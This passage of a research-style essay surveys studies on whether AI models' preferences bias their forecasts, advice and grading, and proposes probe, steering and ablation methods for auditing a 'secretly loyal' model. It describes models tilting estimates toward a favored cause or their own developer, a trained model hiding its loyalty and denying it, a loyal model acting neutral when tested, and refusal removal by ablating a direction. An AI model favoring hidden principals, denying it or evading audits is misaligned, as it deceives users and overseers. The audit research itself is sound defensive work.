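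The effort result does not show whether the models took in the sponsor's promise, because both versions promised the same thing, but the result for harmful outcomes offers some evidence. Zhou and Ackerman picked causes that developers had probably trained models to oppose, removed the refusals, and compared the remaining entries with entries for a competition that had no sponsor. The entries for harmful causes were worse, and the grant abstracts among them won only 29.9 percent of the time. Some of the drop could come from mentioning a sponsor at all, since the control prompt didn't. A sentence about consequences can therefore change the quality of the models' writing enough for the judges to notice, but a preferred outcome did not improve it.

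A larger difference in preference did not reliably raise the preferred side's win rate. Each additional unit of utility between the two outcomes multiplied the odds of the preferred side winning by 1.03 (interval 0.93 to 1.14). The tenth of pairs with the widest gaps had the highest win rate, 57.3 percent, but the rate did not rise steadily as the gap widened. Letting the models reason before writing their essays made no difference either. On LiveCodeBench, a programming test, models solved 57.7 percent of problems when offered a preferred outcome, 59.5 percent when offered a dispreferred one, and 57.3 percent when offered nothing.

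Harmful causes lowered the quality of the writing but low-ranked policies did not, which is odd. Five of the seven models ranked a nationwide ban on abortion last among the policies, so a model that writes badly for causes it opposes would seem likely to write badly for that one. Perhaps the harmful causes were much worse. But developers train models to hold back when they recognize something harmful, and that reaction may have little to do with how a model ranks outcomes. If so, the poor writing is closer to a trained habit than to a general tendency to work for what the model prefers.

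Zhou and Ackerman conclude that preferences measured in this way do not motivate a model the way equivalent preferences might motivate an animal. They did not test the newest frontier models, and they note that such motivation could still appear in other settings.

### Forecasts and advice that lean toward a preference

Betley and colleagues obtained very different results when they asked for estimates instead of good writing. In their donation bet, the one about the spots on all living giraffes, they set the threshold at the median of the answers a model gave when no bet was mentioned. A model that ignored the bet should therefore land on the side that helps the good cause half the time. They measured bias as

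bias = 2(p − 0.5),

where *p* is the share of answers on that side. Across nine questions, Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored about 0.8, which means that 90 percent of their answers helped the good cause. GPT-5.6 scored 0.16, or 58 percent.

Claude Opus 4.6's reasoning on one run shows how this happens. The good cause would benefit from an estimate below 40 million. At the outset, the model described the bet as an attempt at manipulation and resolved to ignore it. It then calculated 54 million and revised its assumptions to get 52.6 million, then 48 million, which it called its honest answer, then 41 million, and finally 36 million, where it stopped.

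These large effects come from a contrast between an unspecified good cause and an unspecified bad one. When Betley and colleagues offered pairs of real charities, only Claude models showed a bias, and only for two of the five pairs, favoring Doctors Without Borders over Greenpeace and UNICEF over the Red Cross. Choosing between software firms is more like choosing between charities than between a good cause and a bad one, so an auditor should expect effects closer to those found with the real charities.

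The questions about AI companies are closer still. In one, a user considering an investment in a named AI company asked for the probability that the AI bubble would pop within five years. In another, the user shared a post in which Gary Marcus, a critic of language models, tagged a company, and asked how likely it was that *any* company would reach artificial general intelligence through language models. For each question, Betley and colleagues compared answers when the prompt named the model's own developer with answers when it named one of five other companies. They collected 1,000 answers per company for each of three wordings. In the table, positive numbers are percentage-point shifts in the developer's favor, and each range runs from the lowest to the highest of the three wordings.

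| Model | Bubble question | Post about language models |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +0.1 to +3.7 | −0.3 to +2.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | +5.0 to +8.1 | +1.4 to +6.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | +1.1 to +4.9 | +1.3 to +4.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | −0.6 to +0.7 | −1.0 to +0.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | −1.0 to +0.7 | −1.2 to +1.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −1.7 to −0.5 | −9.7 to +0.4 |

On average, Claude Opus 4.7 estimated the risk of the bubble popping as 6.5 points lower when the user was considering Anthropic. For the GPT models, the average difference was close to zero, but it varied by up to about a point in either direction depending on the wording. An auditor who tried only one wording might mistake such a shift for favoritism. Gemini's answers were less favorable to Google, its own developer, mostly because of one wording of the question about the post.

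A difference of a few percentage points can't be compared directly with the 76.8 percent that Zhou and Ackerman got by asking for effort, because the two scales differ. The published intervals allow a rough conversion for Claude Opus 4.8 on the bubble question. If its answers roughly follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen answer about Anthropic would be lower than a randomly chosen answer about another company about 64 percent of the time. That is well above the 51.2 percent for writing quality, though no Claude model took part in the writing experiment.

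Betley and colleagues also tested career advice. The user had an interesting job at one AI company and an offer of better-paid but duller work at another. The user asked only for a list of relevant research papers with short summaries. A judge model scored each summary from 0, a clear argument for staying, to 100, a clear argument for leaving. All the Claude models tested made the research sound more favorable to leaving when the offer came from Anthropic than when the user already worked there. GPT models did not favor OpenAI, and Gemini leaned slightly against Google.

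With Claude Fable 5, part of the difference came from a paper on "job crafting", the idea that employees can reshape a dull job into a better one. The model cited it in 50 percent of answers when Anthropic was making the offer and in 15 percent when Anthropic was the current employer. Its summaries of the paper were also more favorable to leaving when the offer came from Anthropic, with an average score of 60 instead of 53. A user who saw only one answer could hardly have noticed either effect. However, Fable 5 mentioned a possible conflict of interest in more than half of its answers about offers from Anthropic, which the other models almost never did.

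In the grading task, coding agents chose the best of four answers to each question. Claude Haiku 4.5 had written all the answers, but the file attributed them at random to two Anthropic models and two OpenAI models. On mathematical proofs, an agent running Claude Opus 4.7 picked the answer labeled Claude Opus 3 37 percent of the time and the one labeled GPT-4o 26 percent of the time. An agent running GPT-5.4 treated those two labels equally on the proofs but favored GPT-4o on ordinary chat questions.

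When Betley and colleagues asked for ratings of chat ability, each agent rated the rival's model slightly above the one it had favored on chat questions. This suggests that the agents did not favor their own developer's model only because they believed it was more capable. However, a third agent, running a Qwen model, also favored the Anthropic labels despite having no tie to Anthropic. A Claude model had written every answer, so those labels may have looked more plausible.

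### How much to read into these leanings

In most of these tasks, Betley and colleagues infer a model's value from the same behavior that the value is supposed to explain, and they acknowledge that this risks getting the value wrong. They do not assume that a model that supports its developer in one context will do so in others. They developed most of the tasks by trying them on Claude models, so the results probably make Claude look worse relative to its competitors than a neutral set of tasks would.

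The GPT models' neutrality about OpenAI does not seem to come from a general ability to keep preferences out of their answers. When users asked GPT-5.5 to choose at random between two leisure activities, the correlation between its stated liking for an activity and how often it picked that activity was 0.82. When the model had a clock to use as a source of randomness, the correlation was still 0.53, because it often decided how to interpret the time after seeing it. The correlation fell to 0.14 only when the model had a coin-flip tool. GPT-5.5 more likely has no strong preference for OpenAI, although it might also have been choosing what it thought was best for the users.

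It is unclear whether the Claude models' leaning reflects a favorable belief about Anthropic or a disposition to serve it. Admiring Anthropic is no reason to expect the AI bubble to last longer, so an accurate forecaster who admired the company would give the same number for every company. Either warm associations with the name spill over into the forecast, or the model adjusts the forecast to help Anthropic get the investment. The question about the post slightly favors spillover, because the user there has no money to invest and a higher number would do little for Anthropic. But none of the questions varied how much Anthropic stood to gain, so a stake regression cannot be run on these results.

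Training may have contributed in either case. Anthropic trains Claude on what it calls a constitution, which discusses the company's mission and Claude's importance to its commercial success. It also says that Claude should not privilege Anthropic's interests when deciding how to help users. Betley and colleagues therefore think the bias is probably a failure to balance these considerations rather than something Anthropic intended.

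### Trying harder to pay a favored recipient

An exploratory experiment in the same work seems to contradict Zhou and Ackerman. Betley and colleagues told models to send a small amount of bitcoin to a named recipient, using a payment tool that always returned an error. They counted how many times each model tried before giving up, over 50 runs per recipient. In a separate conversation, they asked each model how much it would like a donation to that recipient, on a scale from 0 to 100.

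Models' stated liking for a recipient correlated with the average number of attempts they made for it. The correlation was 0.62 for Claude Opus 4.8, 0.50 for GPT-5.5 and 0.42 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. With only about 15 recipients, the Claude correlation is the only one that would pass the usual 5 percent significance threshold, and its 95 percent confidence interval would run from roughly 0.2 to 0.9.

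A model could also persist for reasons other than liking the recipient. GPT-5.5 refused to pay the Democratic National Committee in all 50 runs and the Trump campaign in 47, but refused to pay the Chinese Communist Party in only 16. This looks more like a rule about American elections than a ranking of recipients. The researchers excluded refusals from the count, but a model that comes close to refusing may also give up sooner. Claude and Gemini tried hardest when they could choose the recipient themselves, even though the experiment also assigned those same recipients, so making the choice apparently mattered in addition to whom they chose.

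### Reconciling the results

Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) looked at both advice and task performance in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*. According to Zhou and Ackerman's summary, models gave donation advice and refused requests in line with their preferences, but those preferences had mixed or no effects on how well the models performed tasks. Like the contrast between the leaning forecasts and the unaffected essays, this suggests that preferences affect a model's judgments and recommendations more readily than the quality of its work.

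Kimi K2.5 took part in both of the other studies, so its results offer a rough check on whether the contrast between judgment and quality is just a difference between models. It wrote no better for the outcomes it preferred, but its estimates in the donation bet favored the good cause more than those of its successor, Kimi K2.6. The contrast is therefore probably not just a difference between models. It could still be a difference between preferences, since the bet set good against bad, while the writing task set one ranked outcome against another.

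The choice of models could also explain part of the difference. Zhou and Ackerman tested no Claude or Gemini models, which showed some of the largest biases in the donation bet. Their only OpenAI model was a small relative of GPT-5.4, which did not lean toward OpenAI in its forecasts. If they repeated the writing experiment with Claude Opus 4.7 and offered it outcomes that help or hurt Anthropic, a null result would be much stronger evidence that preferences do not affect quality.

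The payment experiment fits the distinction if persistence counts as a kind of judgment. After each error, the model decides whether to try again or report back to the user. In one run, Claude Opus 4.8 tried three times to pay The Humane League, an animal charity, then stopped and asked how to proceed. The number of attempts varied, but their quality did not. Still, calling this judgment is a little too convenient, because writing an essay also involves many small decisions about whether to keep improving it.

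An experiment could separate favorable beliefs about a sponsor from a disposition to serve it by letting a model decide how many drafts to write for each sponsor. Judges would then compare the final texts. If preferred sponsors got more drafts and better texts, the model's preferences would affect quality through persistence. If the extra drafts didn't lead to better texts, the distinction would hold up.

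Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, give a reason not to rely too heavily on the distinction between decisions and quality of work. They measured models' preferences with 15 established tests, such as dividing money with another person, and then had the models play three games in which private gain conflicted with the good of the group or the environment. The preferences from the tests did not consistently predict choices in the games, even though these choices were plainly decisions and didn't involve quality of work.

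Abels and colleagues found that models of behavior fitted to one game helped predict choices in the others. The fitted models included both preferences and ways of failing to act on them, such as looking only one step ahead or repeating the previous move. How well a language model's measured preferences predict its behavior may therefore depend on how closely the new situation resembles the one in which researchers measured them. For example, choosing between recipients closely resembles giving donation advice but is nothing like producing a good translation.

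Most of the tasks in which preferences had an effect also gave the model a lot of freedom. For example, nobody knows how many spots all living giraffes have, and many different lists of papers could answer the question about the job. Removing that freedom sometimes removed the effect, as it did when GPT-5.5 had a coin to flip. Similarly, telling the graders to load only the columns with questions and answers made both of them unbiased. A milder instruction, to load the columns suitable for a fair assessment, made Claude unbiased but not GPT-5.4.

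### What a favorable belief alone tells an auditor

If a probe finds that a model favors the accounting firm, the auditor has reason to check the model's forecasts, grades and open-ended recommendations for a modest bias toward it. The Claude results suggest looking for shifts of a few percentage points. Someone reading individual answers could miss shifts that small, but they could still matter to a bank that asks the same question thousands of times. The auditor has much less reason to expect the model to write better reports or translations for the firm than for its competitors. Even the bias in advice is only a possibility, because these experiments measured preferences through choices, ratings or the biased answers themselves, rather than by probing the model's internal representations.

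The auditor cannot infer that a model is disposed to serve an entity from its favorable belief about that entity, or from a small bias in its advice. Commercial models have such biases without any known attempt to make them secretly loyal, so a shift of six points toward a model's own developer is not good evidence of a disposition to serve it.

A clear difference in the quality of work would be more surprising, because preferences had little effect in Zhou and Ackerman's experiment. If a model consistently wrote better reports for the firm than for matched controls, an ordinary favorable belief would be a poor explanation, and a disposition to serve or a trained habit would become more likely. Finding no difference would be informative only if an appeal for effort improved the same model's reports and the auditor's judges detected the improvement.

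## Searching for a disposition to serve

If a model writes better reports for the accounting firm than for its rivals, the sentiment probe described earlier is unlikely to show why. The probe reads activations at the firm's name in a neutral sentence. Favorable beliefs about the firm should be detectable there, but there is no reason to expect a model that only serves the firm to represent it differently when its name merely appears in a list.

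A disposition to serve the accounting firm Northgate should appear at the point where the model chooses an answer or action, and it should follow the firm's interests regardless of the text's tone. Suppose a scathing review of Northgate would scare off a hostile bidder, while a glowing profile would attract the tax authorities. A sentiment probe would score the profile higher, but in a model that serves Northgate, some internal signal should favor publishing the review.

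Most conversations offer no way to help the firm, so much of the time there may be no signal. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* points out that a loyal model has to assess an opportunity even when it decides not to take it. An auditor could therefore check whether the model gives substantial probability to the option that helps the firm while choosing another. If the loyalty depends on a password, such traces may appear only when the password is present.

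Haralambiev (2026) argues in *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* that probes for conscious deceit can miss a model that regards its conduct as justified. Looking for signs of deceit is therefore not a safe substitute for looking for a disposition to serve.

### How researchers separated harmfulness from refusal

The best precedent for separating an assessment from a choice is research on how models refuse dangerous requests. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters and found a direction in each that controlled refusal. Ablating the direction made the model comply with harmful requests, and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones. With the direction added, one model declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.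 These results did not establish whether the direction represented danger or only the act of refusing.

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, investigated this in three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. A chat model receives the user's request followed by a few formatting markers that open its own turn. Zhao and colleagues compared activations at the last token of the request with activations at the last marker. They paid particular attention to mistakes, where the model accepted a harmful request or refused a harmless one.

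At the end of the request, harmful requests that a model went on to accept resembled other harmful requests, but at the last marker they resembled requests that the model accepts. Harmless requests that it refused showed the opposite pattern. The models therefore seemed to represent harmfulness at the end of the request and the decision to refuse at the last marker. Removing the markers also weakened refusal. Llama 3's refusal rate for harmful requests fell from 96 percent to 59 percent.

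Zhao and colleagues then computed a harmfulness direction at the first position and a refusal direction at the second, each as a difference between group averages. Steering along either direction could make a model refuse harmless requests. In Llama 3, the harmfulness direction produced refusals in 94 percent of cases at the best layer, and the refusal direction did so in 100 percent. The harmfulness direction was much less effective in the other two models. Refusal rates alone could not show that the two directions did different things.

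The researchers therefore designed the *reply inversion task*, in which judging a request harmful and refusing it call for different words. It works as follows:

1. The prompt describes a harmless request, such as how to "kill the lights" in a room, and then asks whether it could cause harm. The model must answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. Without any steering, it should answer "No".
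2. The researchers add the harmfulness direction to the activations for the request. The model starts to answer "Certainly", as it would if it judged the request to be harmful.
3. They add the refusal direction instead. The model generally still answers "No", which is the right answer and also a typical word of refusal.
4. They repeat the test with a harmful request, for which the unedited answer should be "Certainly". Subtracting the harmfulness direction changes the answer to "No", while subtracting the refusal direction does not.

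The strength of the effect depended on the kind of harm. For requests involving hate, harassment or violence, subtracting a harmfulness direction computed from the same category made Qwen2 answer "No" 100 percent of the time at the best layer. A direction averaged over all categories made it answer "No" 52 percent of the time, and one computed from political campaigning did so 32 percent of the time.

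The 94 percent refusal rate in Llama 3 makes the separation less clean, but a natural explanation is that harmfulness is a reason to refuse, so changing a model's assessment of harm should also change whether it refuses. The refusal direction changed whether the model refused without reversing its assessment of harm. Zhao and colleagues found a similar separation when they fine-tuned models on 50 to 400 examples of accepting harmful requests. The models began to comply, but their internal representation of harmfulness barely changed.

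However, the two interventions differed in where they were applied as well as in direction, which weakens the comparison. Zhao and colleagues applied the harmfulness direction only to tokens before the question about harm, but applied the refusal direction to the whole prompt because it had almost no effect when applied to the request alone.

Later work supports the separation in some models but not in others. *HARC* (2026) reports a similar structure in five model families. In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) found that steering along a harmfulness direction reversed 33 percent of one Qwen model's judgments. In a Llama model, it reversed 23 percent of judgments at first, but none when the test was repeated with steering of a standard size and random directions for comparison.

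The same work tested whether removing refusal leaves moral judgment intact. In OLMo-3, ablating the refusal direction reduced refusals from 25 percent to zero, while accuracy on moral judgments fell only from 75 to 73 percent. In Llama 3.1, accuracy fell from 75 to about 60 percent, while ablating random directions hardly affected it. An auditor therefore can't assume that assessment and choice are separable in one model because they were in another.

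### Building pairs of decisions

To apply this approach to loyalty, the auditor needs decisions that differ only in who benefits. Suppose a standards committee asks the model whether to adopt a file format, and users would be equally well off either way. In one version of the prompt, adoption will bring work to Northgate and make no difference to Southfield, a similar firm. In the other, the firms swap roles. Both names appear in both versions, so a habit of reacting to Northgate's name should have little effect on the comparison.

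Half the questions should ask whether to adopt the format and half whether to reject it. Otherwise, the auditor may find a direction for "yes" and mistake it for a disposition to serve. *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace* (2026) found that an activation-based measure of a model's judgment got worse when "No" expressed a positive judgment.

The auditor records the activations *h* just before the answer and computes

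d = mean(h | Northgate benefits) − mean(h | Southfield benefits).

Any capable model will show some difference, so the auditor repeats the calculation with many pairs of controls, including Southfield and a third firm. If the difference is unusually large for Northgate, *d* is a promising candidate for steering and ablation.

The auditor can find a second candidate direction by sorting the decisions by what the model chose, then subtracting the average activations before choices that did not help Northgate from the average before choices that did. This method works only if the model makes both kinds of choice. Arditi and colleagues found their refusal direction by contrasting harmful and harmless requests. Zhao and colleagues compared requests that a model refused with requests that it accepted, which is closer to this second method.

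It also helps to compare the model with an earlier version. Reblitz-Richardson found that the refusal direction in the finished OLMo-3 had little in common with its nearest counterpart before fine-tuning (a cosine of 0.155), while the model's representation of moral content had formed almost completely during pretraining. If loyalty training works similarly, it might add a new direction at the point of choice and leave the older representation of the firm mostly unchanged.

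Finding where a model makes its choice takes some care. In Llama 3.1, Reblitz-Richardson consistently weakened refusals by removing harmful content from the activations in earlier layers, but not at layer 16, apparently because the decision was already fixed by then. In GPT-OSS, which reasons before answering, the decision could change during the reasoning. Inserting an argument for refusal made it refuse all seven harmless requests tested, and inserting one for compliance made it accept six of ten harmful requests. With such a model, the auditor should compare activations at several points in the reasoning as well as at the end of the prompt.

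Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) searched for generosity in a similar way in *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*. They had Llama 3.1 8B play the Dictator Game, in which a player divides 100 units of money with an anonymous recipient. The prompts were identical except for one word, which told the model to be generous or selfish. The model gave away an average of 49.1 percent when told to be generous, 22.1 percent when told to be selfish, and 46.4 percent without either instruction.

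Zhang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into many separate features, few of them active at once. They selected the 2,048 features that best distinguished the generous condition from the selfish one. Some promoted words about dividing money, such as "split" and "zero", while others promoted emotional words, such as "hate" and "fun". Replacing the values of the money-dividing features with those from the opposite condition changed how much the model gave, but doing the same with the emotional features had little effect.

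This is encouraging for telling service apart from favorable sentiment, because the features that differed between the conditions included both kinds, and only one kind had much effect on the choice. But the model was following an explicit instruction, and the recipient had no name. An undisclosed preference for one company might be harder to find.

### Testing a candidate direction

According to *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026), a direction that controls a behavior should pass both steering and ablation tests. Adding *d* should therefore make the model more often choose the answer that helps Northgate, whether that answer is "yes" or "no". Ablating *d* should bring the rate of such choices back to the rate for control firms.

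The test decisions should differ in kind from those used to find the direction. If the auditor found it with file formats, the test could involve choosing a supplier for a software library or choosing which of two equally relevant court cases to cite. Zhang and colleagues tried their generosity direction on the Trust Game, where a player invests money with someone who may or may not return a share. The model invested 16.4 percent of its money without steering, 43.2 percent when they added the direction and 2.8 percent when they subtracted it. Steering made almost no difference on three arithmetic puzzles with no social element, so the direction did not simply push numbers up or down.

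The effect of removing a direction must also be compared with the effect of removing a random direction of the same size. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) describes models with deliberate damage that made them write like people with aphasia, a language disorder. Removing a direction derived from the damage eliminated the symptoms in 53 of 54 cases, almost always by scrambling the output. Removing a random direction eliminated them in 50 or 51 cases, so the first result is little evidence that the derived direction was specific to the symptoms.

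Steering can also change an answer without using the process that normally produces it. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) steered one model to put verbs into the past tense and another to translate English into Spanish. The steering vectors they needed were 77 and 26 times as long as the typical difference between the model's activations when it was doing the task and when it was not. Vectors as long as that difference had little effect. An auditor who needs such a large vector to make a model favor Northgate has learned only that steering can force the model to do so.

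The auditor should therefore measure how far apart the two versions of a decision normally lie along *d*, and start by steering by that amount. Better still, the auditor can copy the component along *d* from one version into the other. If Northgate benefits from adoption in the first version and from rejection in the second, this edit changes what the model seems to represent about Northgate's interests without changing the prompt. A model that serves Northgate should then choose the option that benefits Northgate in the version the component was copied from. An ordinary model might change its answer to a question about who benefits, but its choice should stay the same.

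### The double dissociation

The most convincing result would be to find two directions, one that changes the model's assessment of Northgate without changing how often it helps the firm, and another that changes how often it helps without changing its assessment. Neuroscientists call this pattern a double dissociation.

The auditor can take the assessment direction from the earlier search with sentiment and attribute probes. To measure assessment, the auditor can reuse the security chief's confidential question about whether the company will pass its inspection. The choices should be decisions where Northgate's quality is irrelevant. If the question were which software to buy, a lower opinion of Northgate ought to change the recommendation, and the dissociation would disappear because quality matters to that choice.

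Here is an invented example with 400 decisions. For control firms, the model chooses the helpful option half the time.

| Intervention | Forecast chance that Northgate passes | Choices that help Northgate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 62% |
| Ablate assessment direction | 64% | 61% |
| Ablate service direction | 79% | 51% |
| Ablate random direction | 80% | 62% |

If the runs are independent, the difference between two percentages in the last column has a standard error of about 3.5 points. The fall from 62 to 51 percent is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, but the fall from 62 to 61 percent could easily be.

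Either ablation alone would allow a simpler explanation. If only ablating the service direction had an effect, forecasts might be harder to influence than choices. The other ablation rules this out, because it lowered the forecast from 80 to 64 percent without influencing choices.

The result would still not prove that the model has two completely separate mechanisms. *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations* (2026) reports a double dissociation between changing the length of a model's activations and changing their direction. Changing length reduced accuracy on subject-verb agreement by 20.4 points, compared with 1.6 for changing direction. Changing direction did much more damage to general text prediction. Larger changes of either kind harmed both abilities, so the paper claims only a partial separation.

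Zhao and colleagues did not quite show a double dissociation, because their harmfulness direction also affected refusal. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) came closer in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, which studied models that flatter users or agree with their mistakes. Steering a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters toward false agreement changed that behavior by 16.6 percentage points on average across layers, while no other behavior they measured changed by more than about 1 point on average. Steering toward praise changed praise by 9.3 points, and the largest side effect was 0.4 points. The separation was less clean in a Llama model, where praise changed by 38.8 points and the largest side effect was 7.9.

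Their results also show that a model can represent two states differently even when they lead to the same answer. When a model agrees with a user's correct claim, it repeats the claim, just as it does when it goes along with a false one. In the Qwen model's early layers, the directions for these two kinds of agreement were almost identical, with a cosine of about 0.99, but by layer 25 the cosine was about 0.07. A model might likewise represent recommending Northgate because its software is good differently from recommending it because the sale helps Northgate.

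### Partial patterns and trained habits

Real audits will often produce less tidy patterns. The table gives the most likely interpretation of each, assuming that random directions have no comparable effect.

| Changing the assessment direction alters | Changing the service direction alters | Most likely interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Assessment only | Choices only | A favorable belief and a separate disposition to serve |
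| Assessment and choices | Choices only | The model favors the firm partly because it thinks well of it |
| Assessment only | Nothing | A favorable belief, with no disposition found |
| Nothing | Choices only | A disposition or a habit, with no sign that a belief matters |
| Assessment and choices | Assessment and choices | A shared mechanism, or interventions that are too crude |

In the second pattern, which resembles harmfulness and refusal in Llama 3, the model may serve Northgate because of its favorable view of that firm in particular, or it may tend to help any firm it considers good. The auditor can distinguish these by raising the model's assessment of Southfield by the same amount. If the model's choices then start to help Southfield, it has a general preference for firms it considers good.

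The third pattern could mean that the auditor looked at the wrong layer or tested decisions that gave the model no real opportunity to serve the firm. For the fourth, the auditor should check that the assessment direction can change the model's opinion of another firm before concluding that opinion doesn't affect its decisions. For the last pattern, it makes sense to repeat the test with smaller interventions and to remove from each direction whatever it shares with the other. When Vennemeyer and colleagues did this, they could still steer each behavior separately.

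Cosines are less useful for deciding whether two directions are the same. Reblitz-Richardson found that activations at the point of choice vary along only 8 to 15 effective dimensions, so unrelated directions can have sizable cosines by chance. In OLMo-3, about one in twenty pairs of unrelated directions would have a cosine above 0.41. An auditor who found a cosine of 0.4 between the assessment and service directions could not conclude that they had much in common.

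A trained habit can also have a direction that changes choices. Ablating it would stop the model from recommending Northgate when asked shopping questions, so an auditor who tested only those questions might think they had found a disposition to serve the firm. But the ablation should have little effect on an unfamiliar decision about file formats. If the model were asked to list companies under investigation for fraud, adding the direction would make it mention Northgate more often, even though this harms the firm.

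The monopoly case described earlier can be used as a loyalty version of the reply inversion task. A regulator asks whether Northgate dominates its market, and Northgate would benefit from the answer "no". Adding the assessment direction, or a direction for habitual praise, should make "yes" more likely, while adding the service direction should make "no" more likely. If the service direction also makes "yes" more likely, it probably has more to do with praise than with Northgate's interests. The auditor should include a second question for which "yes" would help Northgate, in case the direction only makes the word "no" more likely.

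### Where the comparison with refusal may fail

Refusal is unusually easy to study because models refuse in a few stock phrases, usually at the start of an answer, and developers train them to do so across many kinds of request. A loyal model, by contrast, might cite one court case instead of another, fail to mention a security flaw or do slightly less work for a competitor. These actions share no wording, and some are omissions, so there may be no single position in an answer where an auditor can expect to detect the model's choice to serve.

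A model can often recognize a harmful request from the request itself, but it can't tell whether a file format helps Northgate without knowing something about Northgate's products. A small model might fail to make that judgment and so appear to have no disposition to serve. Zhao and colleagues call their study an "existence proof" and warn that the findings may not extend to models larger than the ones they tested.

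Loyalty also differs from refusal because a model has little reason to hide that it refuses things, while a secretly loyal model may behave neutrally when it suspects a test. The activations before its answer could then reflect caution as much as loyalty, so decisions that resemble ordinary work make better tests than obvious puzzles about two firms.

Harmfulness directions varied between categories of harm much more than refusal directions did, with average cosines as low as about 0.6, compared with about 0.9 for refusal. Loyalty could show the reverse pattern, where a model has one general representation of what benefits a company but a separate tendency to act for each principal. LoyalLens failed to transfer a direction from one principal to another, which is at least compatible with this. An auditor may therefore have to search separately for each suspected principal. *How Secret Loyalty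 Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* notes that the plausible principals, such as states, large companies and powerful individuals, form a long but finite list.

### Whether a disposition has to be in one place

A more basic objection is that a disposition to serve may not correspond to any single thing inside the model. On the dispositionalist view, a model could serve Northgate through many small tendencies, such as one for contracts and another for code, with no common direction for an auditor to find.

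Even refusal is less unified than it first appeared. *Minionese* (2026) summarizes later work by Wollschläger and colleagues, who found families of directions that could control refusal, rather than a single direction. Reblitz-Richardson traced which attention heads contribute to the decision to refuse in OLMo-3. The most important head accounted for 11.7 percent of the effect attributed to heads, and it took 67 heads to account for 80 percent.

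Many components contributed to OLMo-3's decision to refuse, but ablating one direction was enough to stop it from refusing. A disposition to serve could work similarly, with different parts of the model recognizing opportunities to serve the entity in contracts and in code, but influencing the choice along the same direction.

Causal tests can also help when there is no such meeting point. Shih and colleagues trained models to track a changing state through a series of moves. For one set of rules, disabling a single connection between two positions removed 94 percent of the effect they were studying. For another set, disabling any single component removed at most 24 percent, so testing components one at a time would have suggested that none mattered much. Disabling a group of four connections removed 68.7 percent.

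An auditor can follow the same strategy by computing a separate direction for each kind of decision and then ablating several together. Removing more directions does more overall damage to the model, so the auditor should compare the result with that of ablating an equal number of random directions. If ablating the directions for contracts and code also reduces favoritism in hiring advice, the tendencies have something in common. If each direction affects only its own kind of decision, the model has either a collection of habits or a scattered disposition.

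The objection is therefore a good reason not to clear a model after a single search finds nothing, but it is a weaker reason not to search, because any tendency that changes the model's choices must act through some of its activations. This reply is hardest to defend for a loyalty whose parts each have a tiny effect and operate only in rare situations. An auditor might need more examples of those situations than anyone could write, and would then have to rely mainly on the model's behavior.

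## Reading the results together

An entry in Apart Research's Secret Loyalties Hackathon shows how much an auditor can learn from a model's behavior alone. One participant examined a 7-billion-parameter model that the organizers had trained to favor an undisclosed principal. The model denied having hidden loyalties or instructions when asked directly. The participant then gave it identical business and legal scenarios, changing only the company's name. For the control company, the model recommended strict economic metrics and regulatory scrutiny. For the other company, it made excuses for market concentration, softened its compliance advice and suggested public-relations strategies.

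Even if this double standard held up against twenty control companies, any of the three states could explain it. A model that thinks highly of a company may see less danger in its market share. A model that serves the company has a reason to protect it from regulators, and a model with a trained habit may have learned to answer gently when that name comes up. The public-relations advice looks most like service, but a habit could produce it too. The comparison changed only the company's name, so it could not show whether the favorable treatment depended on the model's opinion of the company or on what the company stood to gain.

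### Eight patterns of results

Suppose the auditor then collects three results for the same model and company. In the table, "Favor" means that a validated probe scores the company well above its matched controls. "Stake" means that the model helps the company more when the company has more to gain, and that this increase is steeper than for the controls. "Signal" means that adding or ablating a direction at the point of choice changes how often the model helps the company, but doing the same with random directions does not.

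| Favor | Stake | Signal | Best explanation | Main rival | Next test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Favorable belief and disposition to serve | Favorable belief and a general wish for good outcomes | News that the company does harm |
| Yes | Yes | No | Favorable belief and a general wish for good outcomes | Disposition spread over many directions | News of harm, then ablating several directions together |
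| Yes | No | Yes | Favorable belief that affects advice | Trained habit alongside the belief | News of harm |
| Yes | No | No | Favorable belief alone | Narrow loyalty without its trigger | The same choices with plausible triggers |
| No | Yes | Yes | Disposition to serve without a high opinion | Support for a cause the company shares | The company abandons the cause |
| No | Yes | No | Disposition whose signal the search missed | Chance, if the auditor tried many companies | New decisions about this company only |
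| No | No | Yes | Trained habit | Disposition that ignores the size of the stake | An unfamiliar way to help |
| No | No | No | No favoritism | Dormant loyalty, or tests that are too weak | The same tests on a copy with a planted loyalty |

The top two rows differ less than they appear to, because failing to find a signal is weak evidence that there is none. In both cases, the auditor should next test whether the slope remains when the news about the company is bad.

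One motive can also hide the effect of another. In the funding email experiment in *Why Did My Model Do That?*, Kimi K2.5 disclosed misconduct in 65 percent of runs. Removing the ethical content lowered this to 35 percent, but the rate approached zero only when the researchers removed several motives at once. Moving the company from Myanmar to Sweden made no difference at first, but it lowered the rate noticeably after they had removed some of the stronger motives. Similarly, if a model both likes a company and serves it, either state may be enough to produce the recommendation, and ablating just one may change nothing. The auditor should ablate both together before concluding that neither matters. The double dissociation in the previous section avoids part of this problem because it measures opinion and service by different outcomes.

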